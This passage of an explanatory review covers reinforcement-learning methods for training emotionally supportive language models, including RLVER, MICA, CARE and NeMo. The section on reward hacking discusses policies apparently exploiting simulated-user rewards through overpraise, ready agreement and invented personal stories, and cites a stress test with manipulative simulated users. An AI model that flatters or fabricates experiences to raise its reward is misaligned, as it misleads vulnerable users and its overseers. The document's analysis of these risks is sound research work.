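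Wei and colleagues found a way to use difficult characters without wasting practice on hopeless ones. They gave each scenario one of 24 sets of behaviour, which vary how readily the character discloses things, how strongly the character expresses distress, and how far the character trusts the supporter. During training, the system estimates how often the current policy succeeds with each set. Success means a final emotion score above a threshold such as 50. It then gives each set a priority:

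priority = 1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|.

A set gets the highest priority, 1, when the policy succeeds with it half the time. The priority falls to 0.2 at a success rate of 90%, and to zero at 0% or 100%. Sets that the policy has rarely practised with get a bonus, and the system spreads some practice evenly across all sets so that none is dropped permanently. As the policy improves, practice shifts towards behaviour that was previously too difficult.

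This raised Qwen3-8B's average score to 79.2, against 72.0 for ordinary RLVER with the same number of conversations. Three annotators who didn't know which model they were reading rated it 3.5 out of 4, against 3.0 for ordinary RLVER and 2.3 for the untrained model. Adding the 24 sets without choosing among them gave a benchmark score of only 69.4, so the benefit came from matching the difficulty to what the policy could already do, not from variety alone.

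Forgiving characters cheer up at general encouragement, which rewards the policy for offering it. Neither experiment measures this drawback. The policy learned more with the standard simulator, but that simulator also rewarded some of the generic warmth that empathy training should reduce.

### From solutions to praise and empathy

RLVER's policies used different supportive strategies as training went on. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in each reply, then calculated the average change in the emotion score after replies that used each one. At first, the score fell on average after almost every strategy, including the sympathetic ones. With PPO and thinking, "deep empathy" became more than eight times as common, praise also increased, and the score began to rise clearly after both.

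Advice tailored to the person's situation stayed rare throughout training. Replies that contained it lowered the score by about 4 points at first but later raised it, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the policy had learned when to give advice. The policy also moved from below −3 to about +4 on a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy).

Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from "shallow solutions to genuine empathy", but their labels don't fully support that description. "Deep empathy" includes inferring what a person hasn't said, but also restating the problem, agreeing with the person's view, and telling a story from the supporter's own life. In one example given to DeepSeek-V3 as a guide, the supporter remembers crying under the quilt in the last year of high school. A language model that writes this is making it up. The paper reports only the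 total for the category, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from insight and how much from invented stories.

It is also strange that tailored advice and analysis remained so uncommon, since 51 of the 100 test characters want advice, analysis or help with reflection. Even if the other 49 had all finished at 100, these 51 would have had to average about 59 to produce the overall score of 79.2, so many of them must have ended in a better mood than they started in. General advice and reflective questions, which these labels leave out, may account for some of this. Warm replies may also have satisfied characters who were scripted to want something else. Scores for each hidden intention would help settle the question, but the paper gives only the overall score.

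### Is this reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues argue that the policy learned real skill and did not simply exploit the simulator. Their most direct evidence is that the thinking version trained with PPO began with shorter outputs than the version without thinking, and its outputs grew longer only after its scores had pulled ahead. With GRPO, the thinking version's outputs were shorter than the other version's for most of the training. They also argue that 500 scenarios with varied personalities and aims leave no single preference to exploit, and that the score is less opaque than a trained scorer's because it comes with written reasoning.

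The evidence on length is useful because Echo-N1's single-number scorer failed by rewarding longer replies. But a policy can also exploit a scorer in a short reply, by overpraising, agreeing too readily or inventing shared experiences. Varied characters offer some protection, since a character who wants a critical analysis should object to flattery. They offer less if the standard characters also respond well to general encouragement.

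A more basic problem with the evidence about strategies is that Wang and colleagues call a strategy effective when the emotion score rises after it, and that score is also the reward. If the policy had found a phrase that DeepSeek-V3's characters overvalue, that phrase would also appear to have become more effective during training. Distinguishing skill from exploitation of the reward requires a measure independent of that reward.

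*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested what the policy had learned to do, using simulated users who gaslight the supporter, escalate the conflict or press for unconditional validation. RLVER's thinking version, trained with PPO, had a final score of 0.963 with these users, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model, and it detected their hidden intentions 47% more often. The two models did not differ significantly on a separate measure of how well they tracked the user's emotional state.

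So the policy got better at improving a simulated user's mood, but not measurably better at showing that it followed how the mood was changing. S K and colleagues limit this conclusion to observable behaviour with one family of simulators. The policy also got better at detecting hidden intentions, which counts against the idea that it learned only stock phrases. But RLVER's gain on EQ-Bench 3 was small, which suggests that much of what the policy learned was specific to pleasing SAGE's characters.

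## How is the reward divided among the turns of a conversation?

RLVER gives each conversation a single score, based on the character's mood at the end. Suppose the woman who failed her driving test talks to a model for ten turns and her mood ends at 70. In its second reply, the model asked who had suggested the March date, and her answer changed how she saw the problem. In its fifth, it lectured her about practising more. Under GRPO, every word in the ten replies receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the lecture as strongly as the question. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which actions led to a result.

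Training on enough conversations would correct this mistake, because lectures would appear more often in conversations that ended badly. But simulated conversations are slow and expensive to generate, and a training run may include only four for each scenario.

Scoring individual turns is also difficult because GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, and four conversations from one scenario share only their opening message. The woman responds differently to each of the model's first replies, and by the third turn she may be discussing her employer in one conversation and the examiner in another. To compare replies to the same prompt at every turn, the system would have to write four replies to every message it received. After ten turns, this would produce 4¹⁰ conversations, which is more than a million.

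PPO's value function makes this comparison unnecessary, but its errors can build up over a long conversation.

### MICA's reward for each turn

In *MICA* (multi-granularity intertemporal credit assignment), Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose an approximation that requires less compute. The team, which includes people who worked on Echo-N1 and EMPA, turned EMPA from a test into a training environment, much as RLVER had done with SAGE.

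As in EMPA, each scenario starts with three numbers for the simulated person's unmet cognitive, affective and proactive needs, and a judge updates them after every reply. The distance from a state in which all three needs are met is

distance = √(cognitive² + affective² + proactive²),

and the reward for a turn is the amount by which the distance falls:

reward = distance before the reply − distance after it.

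Suppose the woman's needs are (3, 4, 0). She doesn't fully understand her situation, she badly wants someone to acknowledge how she feels, and she doesn't need encouragement to act. The distance is √(9 + 16), or 5. A reply that fully meets her affective need leaves (3, 0, 0), a distance of 3, so the turn earns 2. A reply that makes her feel worse earns a negative reward.

The formula squares each need, so reducing the largest need by a given amount earns the most reward. Starting from (3, 4, 0), reducing the affective need from 4 to 3 earns 0.76, while reducing the cognitive need from 3 to 2 earns 0.53.

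A simpler reward would use the distance itself and treat a shorter distance as better. Zhang and colleagues rejected this because the distance depends mostly on what happened earlier. Imagine two conversations:

| | Needs before | Needs after | Distance after | Fall in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reply, bad situation | (6, 8, 0) | (6, 2, 0) | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Clumsy reply, good situation | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 2.2 | −0.8 |

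The fall in distance ranks the two replies correctly, while distance alone rates the clumsy reply as far better even though it made things worse. In training that pooled all the turns from a scenario and compared their rewards, Qwen3-8B's EMPA score rose from 13.3 to 38.5 when the reward was the fall in distance, but only to 18.2 when it was the distance itself.

The turn rewards add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, because the distances in between cancel out. A policy therefore can't raise its total reward by upsetting the person and then repairing the damage.

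### From rewards to credit

A turn's own reward misses anything that pays off later, such as a good question. MICA therefore also calculates a return for each turn, which includes the rewards from later turns at a discount of 5% per turn:

return = reward now + 0.95 × next reward + 0.95² × the one after that, and so on.

If the model opens by asking the woman about the March date and earns 0, then earns 2 and 1 for the next two replies, the return for the question is 0 + 1.9 + 0.9, or 2.8.

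Returns can be too generous, since a bad reply also collects the progress that later replies make. MICA balances the two measures by turning each into an advantage and averaging them:

- The turn-level advantage compares a turn's return with the returns at the same turn number in the scenario's other conversations.
- The group-level advantage compares a turn's own reward with the rewards for every turn in all of the scenario's conversations.

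Both subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Zhang and colleagues use different comparison groups because returns rose steadily with turn number in their data, so comparing the return of a second turn with that of a ninth would largely reflect their positions in the conversation. The rewards for individual turns showed no such trend, so pooling them is reasonable.

Suppose the opening turns of the four conversations in the example have returns of 2.8, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.6, with the question's return being 2.8. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.86, so the question's turn-level advantage is 1.63. If the average reward across all the turns is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, its group-level advantage is −0.5. The average of the two advantages is 0.56. Because this is positive, training makes the question more probable, even though its own immediate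 reward was 0.

Turns at the same position in different conversations are still not equivalent. If one conversation has brought the distance down to 1 by the fourth turn, its remaining turns can reduce it by at most 1, while those of a conversation still at 8 can reduce it by up to 8. An excellent fifth reply in the first conversation can therefore have a lower return than an ordinary fifth reply in the second. The turn's own reward only partly corrects this.

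### What MICA gained

Zhang and colleagues trained four open models on 727 scenarios. Qwen3-235B simulated the people and judged the replies. They compared MICA with GRPO and with REINFORCE++, which also has no value function but compares rewards across a whole training batch instead of within one scenario.

All the methods used the same turn rewards and the same number of conversations, so the experiment is a fairly clean test of how to divide the reward. GRPO and one version of REINFORCE++ received the total for each conversation, so in effect they learned only from the person's overall progress by the end. The table shows EMPA scores, averaged over three training runs.

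| Model | Before training | GRPO | REINFORCE++, totals | REINFORCE++, turns | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA scored highest at every model size. It beat GRPO by 8 to 30 points, far more than the variation between runs. Much of this lead comes from scoring turns separately. With Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE++ gained 18.6 points when it received separate turn rewards instead of totals, and MICA added another 7.9. With the other models, MICA's more elaborate comparisons added about as much as the separate rewards did.

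Qwen3-32B went from passing 19 of 30 test cases to passing 26.3. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, went from none to 8.7, so it still failed most of them. The researchers didn't train a version with PPO, so it's unclear whether a value function would have done as well.

The gains were much smaller on tests with a different design:

| Model | EQ-Bench, before | EQ-Bench, MICA | EmoBench, before | EmoBench, MICA |
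|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.5 | 55.8 | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 74.5 | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.2 | 72.4 | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.0 | 75.7 | 56.5% | 58.2% |

EmoBench consists of 400 multiple-choice questions about what people feel, why they feel it and how best to respond. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 42.5 points on EMPA but by only 1.3 on EQ-Bench. Smaller gains are expected on EmoBench and EQ-Bench because neither measures progress over a long supportive conversation. But EMPA also uses the same three needs and the same kind of simulated person as the training, so a good deal of what the policy learned may be specific to EMPA.

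### Which parts of MICA matter

Using both kinds of advantage worked better than using either alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8 on EMPA with only the group-level advantage, 54.5 with only the turn-level one and 58.2 with both. The group-level advantage alone also made training less steady, with sudden large updates that using both avoided.

The benefit was smaller in a separate experiment with five trials at each setting. The policy passed 8.0 cases on average with only the group-level advantage, 8.4 with only the turn-level one and 9.0 with both weighted equally. The difference in reliability was clearer, since the number of passes varied more than three times as much without the turn-level advantage as with equal weights.

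Giving more weight to the turn-level advantage also lengthened conversations from about 27 turns to 32. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of sustained support, but successful conversations got longer too, so the policy was taking more turns to reach the same goal. A real person might prefer to get there sooner.

Using MiniMax-M2.5 or GLM-4.7 as the judge during training instead of Qwen3-235B made little difference to the final EMPA scores, which changed by less than 3 points. The three judges gave different amounts of reward but largely agreed on which needs a reply had affected.

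Judges can agree with each other and still be unable to tell a good turn from an average one. In the paper's example conversation, a person who has finally learned to parallel park talks to a policy trained with MICA. The judge gives 11 of the 12 replies the same marks, one point for each need. These include the opening "That's awesome!" and several later replies that praise the person for finding their "own rhythm".

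In the one reply with higher marks, the person has called their driving licence a "certificate of shame", and the model answers that it is a medal they earned along the way. This is the best moment in the conversation, and the judge scored it accordingly. But the judge's marks barely distinguish the other 11 replies from one another, and a formula for dividing credit can't recover differences that the judge didn't record.

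### Playing the conversation forward

Other teams developed the four methods below. None has been tested against MICA, and each team used its own tests, so the results can't be ranked.

RLFF-ESC, which Yang, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Emotional Support Conversations in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, developed, judges a reply by what happens after it. The policy writes several candidate replies to the same conversation. For each one, a simulated seeker answers and the conversation continues until a critic, which is another language model, decides that the problem is resolved or the turns run out. The candidate's score is

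score = (critic's final rating + 1 / number of turns) / 2.

With a final rating of 0.8, a reply scores 0.65 if it leads to a resolution in two turns and 0.46 if the resolution takes eight. This formula rewards faster resolutions, whereas MICA's turn-level advantage led to longer conversations.

All the candidates answer the same message, so their scores can be compared directly. But each score depends on a single simulated future, so a poor reply can score well by chance. Simulating futures throughout training would also be slow. Yang and colleagues therefore ran the simulations beforehand and trained a small scorer to predict whether a reply's score would be above a threshold. GRPO then used the scorer's predictions.

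On ESConv, the trained Qwen2.5-7B resolved the seeker's problem in 41.5% of conversations, compared with 26.5% for the untrained model with the same prompt. GPT-4o played both the seeker and the critic. With a scorer that learned to rank replies instead of sorting them into good and bad, the rate was only 26.9%.

*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFlow, a system that chooses among eight support strategies at each turn. AFlow builds a tree of possible conversations by trying different strategies and simulating up to three further turns. It passes the average reward back to the earlier choices.

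AFlow then treats credit like water flowing through the tree. The amount that reaches any point must equal the total that leaves through its branches, and the amount that reaches an ending must equal that ending's reward. If the balance is exact, then

probability of a strategy = reward reachable after choosing it / all reward reachable from that point.

Suppose asking the woman a question leads to endings whose rewards total 6, while giving advice leads to endings whose rewards total 2. The policy should then ask 75% of the time and advise 25%. Training that only maximised reward would push it towards asking every time, so this rule should help keep its strategies varied.

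With the flow rule, AFlow scored 63.58 out of 100 for matching the strategies in reference conversations, compared with 55.07 without it. A closer match isn't evidence of better support, since a different strategy might have helped the seeker just as much.

### Learning from reactions in hindsight

In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid training on turns that hardly matter. Their method, RAPO (reaction aware policy optimization), starts with recorded conversations from ESConv. GPT-4o reads each full conversation and selects the turns where the supporter's reply changed the seeker's mood or the direction of the conversation. This leaves out routine exchanges such as "I'm sorry to hear that."

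At each selected turn, the policy writes several replies and a simulated seeker reacts to each. A judge reads all the replies and reactions together, ranks the replies and writes a criticism of each one. GRPO trains the policy using the ranking.

The written criticism adds information that a score leaves out. A reply that gives advice too early and a reply that dismisses someone's feelings might both score 0.2, although they need different corrections. Ye and colleagues take the worst reply in each group, show the policy the criticism and the seeker's reaction, and record the probability it then assigns to each word of that reply. They then train the policy to assign similar probabilities without seeing the feedback. Words that look like a mistake given the feedback become less probable, so the training corrects particular words instead of the whole reply.

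RAPO's gains were small. On EmoHarbor, a test that rates support from a simulated user's point of view on a scale from 1 to 5, RAPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 2.10 to 2.27, while GRPO lowered it to 2.02. The part of the score for improving the user's mood rose only from 1.21 to 1.26. When the researchers trained the model by imitation, selecting turns in hindsight raised the score from 1.58 to 1.72, still below the untrained model's score. They didn't test RAPO without the selection, so the selection's contribution to reinforcement learning is unknown.

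### Rewards for caregivers, with a veto for harm

MICA needs a judge to score every turn, and this scoring took about half an hour per training step for its smaller models. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) get turn rewards without this delay. They train models to act as caregivers for people with dementia, mainly so that student caregivers can practise with them.

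Their simulated patient produces speech and labels for behaviour, such as crying or covering the ears. Fixed rules convert these into levels of distress and resistance to care, each from 0 to 3. A turn earns reward when either level falls. Like Zhang and colleagues, they reward the change because an absolute score would penalise a caregiver whose patient was already upset.

The T²-GRPO algorithm combines these turn rewards with three whole-conversation scores for progress on the care task, respect for the patient and the patient's final state. It converts each of the five rewards into a rank between −1 and 1 before adding them. Ranks suit this reward because distress often stays the same, which leaves many turns tied at zero. If seven of eight conversations earn 0 at some turn and the other earns 1, GRPO's formula gives the seven an advantage of −0.38 although nothing went wrong in them.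 Ranking reduces this penalty to −0.14.

Safety is scored outside the sum. A separate judge checks each conversation for serious violations, such as approving something dangerous or coercing a patient who is becoming more upset. If it finds one, every turn in the conversation receives the same fixed penalty, however well the caregiver did otherwise. Song and colleagues intend a conversation with a violation always to score lower than the worst safe conversation. This requires a penalty greater than 5, because the sum of five ranks can be as low as −5.

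The veto is designed to penalise every turn of a dangerous conversation equally, even the harmless ones. The results suggest that this is acceptable if the policy is also trained with detailed rewards for good care. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, as judged by Claude Opus 4.7, which played no part in the training. GDPO is a version of GRPO that normalises each kind of reward separately.

| Training | Care quality (0–1) | Conversations with a violation |
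|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Adding the veto to GDPO cut violations but slightly lowered the quality of care, probably because the policy became more cautious. When turn rewards and ranking were also used, the veto did not lower the quality of care. Even with the veto, about one conversation in 50 contained a serious violation.

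## How can the reward follow what a person needs at each moment?

Assigning credit to individual replies still requires a standard for what makes a reply good. Most of the methods so far apply the same standard throughout a conversation. MICA is a partial exception because it gives the most reward for reducing the person's largest unmet need, but its formula doesn't change during the conversation.

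The woman who failed her driving test may first need someone to acknowledge how much a third failure hurts. Once she is calmer, she may want to understand why this one feels worse than the others, and later she may want help deciding what to tell her employer. A fixed standard will reward the wrong response at some point. One that always favours comfort will reward more sympathy when she has asked how to word an email, and one that always favours advice will reward a plan while she is still in tears.

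Suppose reply A explains that the failed test and the promise about March are separate problems, while reply B acknowledges how much the failure hurts when a job is at stake. A judge gives each reply three scores, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. The numbers here are invented.

| | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Reward, comfort first | Reward, understanding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
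| Reply A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Reply B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

When comfort matters most, the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so reply A earns 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.46. When understanding matters most, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and reply A earns the higher reward. With equal weights, both replies earn 0.57, so the reward doesn't favor either.

### A rubric for every turn

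CARE (context-adaptive rubric evolution), which Huang and colleagues released in September 2026, uses a language model to choose the weights. This rubric generator, built on Qwen3-8B, reads the conversation up to the seeker's latest message, then assigns a weight to each of the three kinds of empathy and writes several criteria for judging the next reply.

In one of the paper's examples, a parent sees a son's withdrawal as a personal failure, and the generator gives affective empathy the largest weight, 0.45. In another, someone is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who won't respond, and proactive empathy gets 0.45.

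The weights in the printed examples range only from 0.25 to 0.45, so they shift the reward less than the weights in the table do. With the parent's weights, reply B would score 0.63 and reply A 0.53. With the weights from an example about a possible breakup, where cognitive empathy gets 0.40, reply A would score only 0.015 higher than reply B. GRPO can turn even that small a difference into a strong training signal, so a slight error in the weights could reverse which reply the policy learns to prefer.

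The generator learned to write rubrics in two stages. For the first, Huang and colleagues took supporter turns from ESConv and a similar collection, both labeled with the supporter's strategies. A fixed list assigns each strategy to one kind of empathy. Questions and paraphrases count as cognitive, reassurance as affective, and suggestions as proactive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the conversation, the supporter's actual reply and these labels, then wrote a rubric for that turn. After two other models checked the rubrics, about 1,500 examples remained for the generator to imitate.

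This stage infers what the seeker needed from what the supporter did. In one example rubric, affective empathy has the lowest weight, partly because "the bulk of the response is dedicated to problem-solving". If the supporter offered solutions too early, the generator learns from the rubric to expect solutions at that point.

The second stage brings in human preferences. The researchers stopped conversations between people and chatbots partway through and had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write the next reply. Three annotators compared each pair of replies, and the majority choice became the label, giving about 2,800 pairs. During training, the generator writes a rubric without seeing either reply, and a judge applies it to both. Each criterion then contributes

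tanh((preferred reply's mark − rejected reply's mark) / 0.7).

The tanh function keeps this contribution between −1 and 1. With marks from 0 to 5, as in the published rubrics, a lead of one point would count as 0.89 and a lead of three points as almost 1, so one lopsided criterion can't swamp the rest. The preference reward averages these contributions within each kind of empathy, multiplies the averages by the rubric's weights and adds them up. The full reward is

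generator's reward = preference reward + 0.1 × alignment + 0.3 × format.

The alignment score starts at 1. It drops by 0.5 if the largest weight isn't on the kind of empathy that the preferred reply used most, and by another 0.5 if a kind missing from that reply has a larger weight than one it contains. The format score is 1 for a correctly structured rubric and 0 otherwise.

### Using the rubrics to train a policy

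Once trained, the generator stays fixed while the policy learns. At each turn, the generator writes one rubric, the policy writes six replies, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash marks all six against that rubric. The policy's reward is the weighted sum from the driving test example, where each score is the average mark for that kind of empathy.

Huang and colleagues use this reward in both RLVER and MICA, replacing the original reward. In the RLVER version, the simulated seeker still takes part in the conversation, but the seeker's emotion score no longer determines the policy's reward. If a reply annoys the seeker, the seeker's complaint can influence the rubric for the next turn, but it does not change the reward for the reply that caused it.

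The researchers then removed parts of the rubric to see which ones mattered. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the Sentient Benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. The untrained model scored 9.1.

| Reward | Score | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE | 91.4 | 72% | 2% |
| Generated criteria, equal weights | 64.2 | 34% | 24% |
| Generated weights, fixed criteria | 41.6 | 1% | 41% |
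| Generator without preference training | 28.2 | 11% | 62% |
| MICA's reward | 22.9 | 1% | 65% |

Replacing the generated criteria with six fixed ones lowered the score more than equalising the weights did, leaving the policy below ordinary RLVER, which scored 46.5 on this test. But changing the rubric at every turn isn't enough by itself. Without preference training, the generator still wrote new weights and criteria for each turn, but the policy trained with it scored only 28.2.

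The last row understates MICA's performance. MICA scored 79.0 in the team's reproduction when it used its own way of dividing credit, so the same reward can do well or badly depending on the training method. CARE also led on two other tests and with two other judges, although the size of its lead varied widely.

The rubrics were much less successful at predicting human choices. On 166 pairs kept out of training, they favoured the reply people had chosen in 59.4% of cases, tied in 11.5% and favoured the other reply in 29.1%. Rubrics from an untrained generator favoured the chosen reply in 49.3% of cases. Excluding ties, training raised the rate from 57% to 67%. With ties included, removing the alignment term lowered the rate from 59.4% to 56.4%, a difference of about five pairs, which could be chance.

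Some of these choices were nearly arbitrary. In one published pair, someone wants to buy a video game online, and both replies agree that this is convenient and ask what sort of game. A small model's replies during training probably differ more, which would make them easier to rank. Still, the rubric's judgments of good replies often differ from people's, so they are weak evidence that CARE's policy gives people what they need.

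The generator's average weights also match only part of the sequence from comfort to understanding to action. Before preference training, cognitive empathy had the largest weight at every stage of a conversation. After preference training, affective empathy had the largest weight until about the eighth turn, when cognitive empathy overtook it. The weight on proactive empathy stayed low on average, although it was the largest in individual cases such as the leaking pipe. The policy's practice conversations lasted only eight turns, so most of its training probably used rubrics that gave affective empathy the most weight.

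### Soothing and guidance as separate rewards

CARE has to infer a person's needs from the conversation. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, instead built a simulated seeker whose needs are directly available for computing the reward. Their simulator, MindFlow, uses characters from SAGE and tracks two states. The emotional state has one number for how pleasant the character's feelings are and one for arousal, or how tense or activated the character is. The cognitive state is a written account of how the character explains the problem and plans to deal with it.

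MindFlow assumes that people are most open to guidance at moderate arousal. Someone who is very agitated, or very flat, needs soothing. Each character has a personal curve, which the paper defines with a rescaled Beta distribution. Written out, it is

cognitive weight = [(x / a)^a × ((1 − x) / (1 − a))^(1 − a)]^d,

where x is the character's current arousal from 0 to 1, a is the level at which the character is most receptive to guidance, and d sets how quickly that receptiveness falls away on either side. The emotional weight is 1 minus the cognitive weight.

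Suppose the woman with the driving test has a = 0.4 and d = 5. If she arrives with an arousal of 0.8, guidance gets a weight of 0.15 and soothing gets 0.85. When her arousal has fallen to 0.5, guidance gets 0.90. If she were so dejected that her arousal was only 0.1, guidance would get 0.21. Bo and colleagues chose a and d by random sampling within set ranges, so the curves represent plausible variety but were not measured from real people.

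The training method NeMo uses this simulator to continue the conversation after each candidate reply, then measures how much the emotional and cognitive scores have changed. Continuing for two turns works best. When both scores move in the same direction, NeMo combines the changes using the current weights. When one score rises and the other falls, it gives each change a weight of 0.5.

This rule stops a gain in the favoured area from outweighing a larger loss in the other. With weights of 0.8 for soothing and 0.2 for guidance, a reply that raises the emotional score by 3 and lowers the cognitive score by 5 would receive a reward of 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, compared with −1 under equal weights.

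But switching between formulas can give the worse of two replies a higher reward. Suppose the woman is now calm, and the weights are 0.2 for the emotional score and 0.8 for the cognitive score. A reply that raises the emotional score by 6 and the cognitive score by 1 earns 1.2 + 0.8, or 2.0. A reply that raises the emotional score by 6 but lowers the cognitive score by 1 triggers equal weights and earns 3.0 − 0.5, or 2.5, although it leaves her understanding the situation less well.

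The table shows results with MindFlow's characters. All the versions start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Cognitive | Emotional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 61.1 | 58.9 |
| RLVER | 59.8 | 74.0 | 66.9 |
| NeMo's warm-up only | 64.4 | 82.6 | 73.5 |
| NeMo, weights always equal | 65.1 | 83.9 | 74.5 |
| NeMo, weights always follow the need | 64.7 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| NeMo | 69.3 | 88.9 | 79.1 |

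NeMo beat RLVER by 12.2 points, but more than half of that lead came from a warm-up stage of supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, DeepSeek-V3.2 was given each character's hidden need and rewrote the policy's replies. The policy was then trained to imitate the rewrites that matched that need. Reinforcement learning added 5.6 points.

Weighting the reward by the person's need at all times worked no better than ignoring the need. Only the version that switched to equal weights during conflicts did clearly better, so these results support combining the two weightings, not using need-based weights alone. NeMo's lead over RLVER shrank to 3.5 points with characters whose curves came from a different range.

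The test also favours NeMo because MindFlow's characters react according to the same curves that set the reward. Before updating a character, the simulator checks whether the reply suits the need that the curve implies. When that need is empathy, for example, a reply counts as a mismatch unless empathy makes up most of it. The test therefore measures how well the policy satisfies the curves it was trained on, which real people may not follow.

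### Criteria for a particular person

Two people at the same point in a conversation can also need different things. Zheng and colleagues address this with PersonaEmp, a dataset they released in June 2026. It draws on logs of real conversations with a chatbot and covers 2,780 users, with an average of about four stored memories each. A language model inferred each user's personality from those memories, then wrote messages the users might send, 5,463 in total. In one, a user who dislikes sport and has a few close friends asks what to do when two of those friends plan an active weekend.

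The reward method PereGRM keeps PERM's four scores and the formula that combines them, but replaces the fixed rubrics for resonation, expression and reception with criteria written for each user. The judge reads the user's memories, inferred personality and situation, writes the criteria, and then scores the reply. It can also repeat this eight times with new criteria and average the scores.

The table shows average ratings out of 5 for users with personality types absent from training. Unlike the DeepSeek judge, the Qwen judge also supplied the reward during training. RLPA is an earlier method that rewards replies for matching a user's preferences.

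| Training of Qwen3-8B | Qwen judge | DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 2.82 |
| PERM | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| RLPA | 4.19 | 3.28 |
| PereGRM | 4.34 | 3.32 |
| PereGRM, eight markings | 4.44 | 3.38 |

PereGRM's lead over PERM fell from 0.30 with the training judge to 0.10 with the outside judge. The lead with the outside judge was 0.39 when the test users had personality types similar to those in training.

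Zheng and colleagues also tested the trained policy with different memories. Its rating was 4.34 with the right user's memories, 4.20 with none and 3.47 with another user's. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore didn't require knowledge of the individual. But the policy did use the memories, and having false information about a person lowered its rating far more than having none.

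PersonaEmp covers only single messages, so PereGRM adapts to the person but not to changes during a conversation. CARE can follow those changes but doesn't adapt to the person, because its generator receives only the current conversation. A reward could combine the two approaches, but it would then depend on two guesses about the person instead of one.

### Who decides what a person needs?

None of the three methods lets the seeker make this decision. CARE relies on past supporters' strategies and then on annotators who read other people's conversations. NeMo relies on a theory about arousal, and PereGRM relies on a language model's interpretation of a few memories.

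*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported with the labels that human readers and language models gave their texts, and found substantial mismatches for both. Human readers did better when they were demographically similar to the writer. Telling the models about the writer's background helped only slightly.

Judging whether a reply shows understanding is also difficult. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts rate 200 supportive conversations. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was typically 0.77 out of 1 on how much practical advice a reply gave, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the seeker's experience. Zheng and colleagues' three annotators barely agreed when rating personalised replies, with an average rank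 correlation of 0.12. A reward that puts more weight on understanding therefore relies more on the score that judges find hardest to give consistently.

Systems may also tend to offer information when people need comfort. *Eliciting and Receiving Online Support* found that people in online groups received information when they asked for it outright, and emotional support when they disclosed events and feelings. A system that looks for explicit requests could easily miss an indirect appeal for comfort. *When support is needed*, a study of a forum for people with alcohol problems, found that those who disclosed negative emotions got a smaller share of emotional support and a larger share of information than others, but expressed more gratitude when emotional support came. A rubric generator that imitates past supporters, as CARE's does in its first stage, could learn the same mistake.

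One remedy is to let seekers choose the kind of reply they get. People interviewed for *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) already do this by prompting the model for it, steering the model, or reloading until they get what they want. A supporter can also ask, "Do you want ideas, or would you rather just talk?" CARE may undervalue that question early in a conversation, because it classes questions as cognitive empathy and affective empathy tends to have the most weight then.

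What people want can also differ from what helps them. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, participants who had written about a stressful event felt slightly closer to someone who sent a comforting message than to someone who offered a new perspective on the event, though the difference could be due to chance. Of the two, the new perspective was what reduced distress, and its effect depended on how participants had first written about the event. A seeker who asks only for sympathy might therefore benefit from some reframing, but a policy that overrides such requests will often be wrong.

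A wrong judgement about what a person needs is hard to spot during training. Suppose the woman wants help with the March date, but the rubric puts comfort first. Reply B scores 0.70 and reply A scores 0.46, so the policy becomes more comforting, and its reward rises just as it would if the rubric were right. CARE's written reasons for its weights make the error easier to find, but only if someone reads them alongside the conversation.

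The seeker's next message is often a better sign of what they need than the arousal curve. In a conversation that Bo and colleagues publish, a simulated seeker worries about someone close who has become withdrawn. By the third message, the seeker is asking for natural ways to start a conversation, yet the arousal curve still gives soothing a weight of 0.61. Two messages later, the seeker asks for a clear "stop point" for when the other person won't talk. The reply lists signs of reluctance and good moments to talk but never says when to stop, yet both of the simulator's scores rise by 5 points.

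A real person might ask again, say that the reply missed the point, or leave. Researchers could count such moments in conversations with people.

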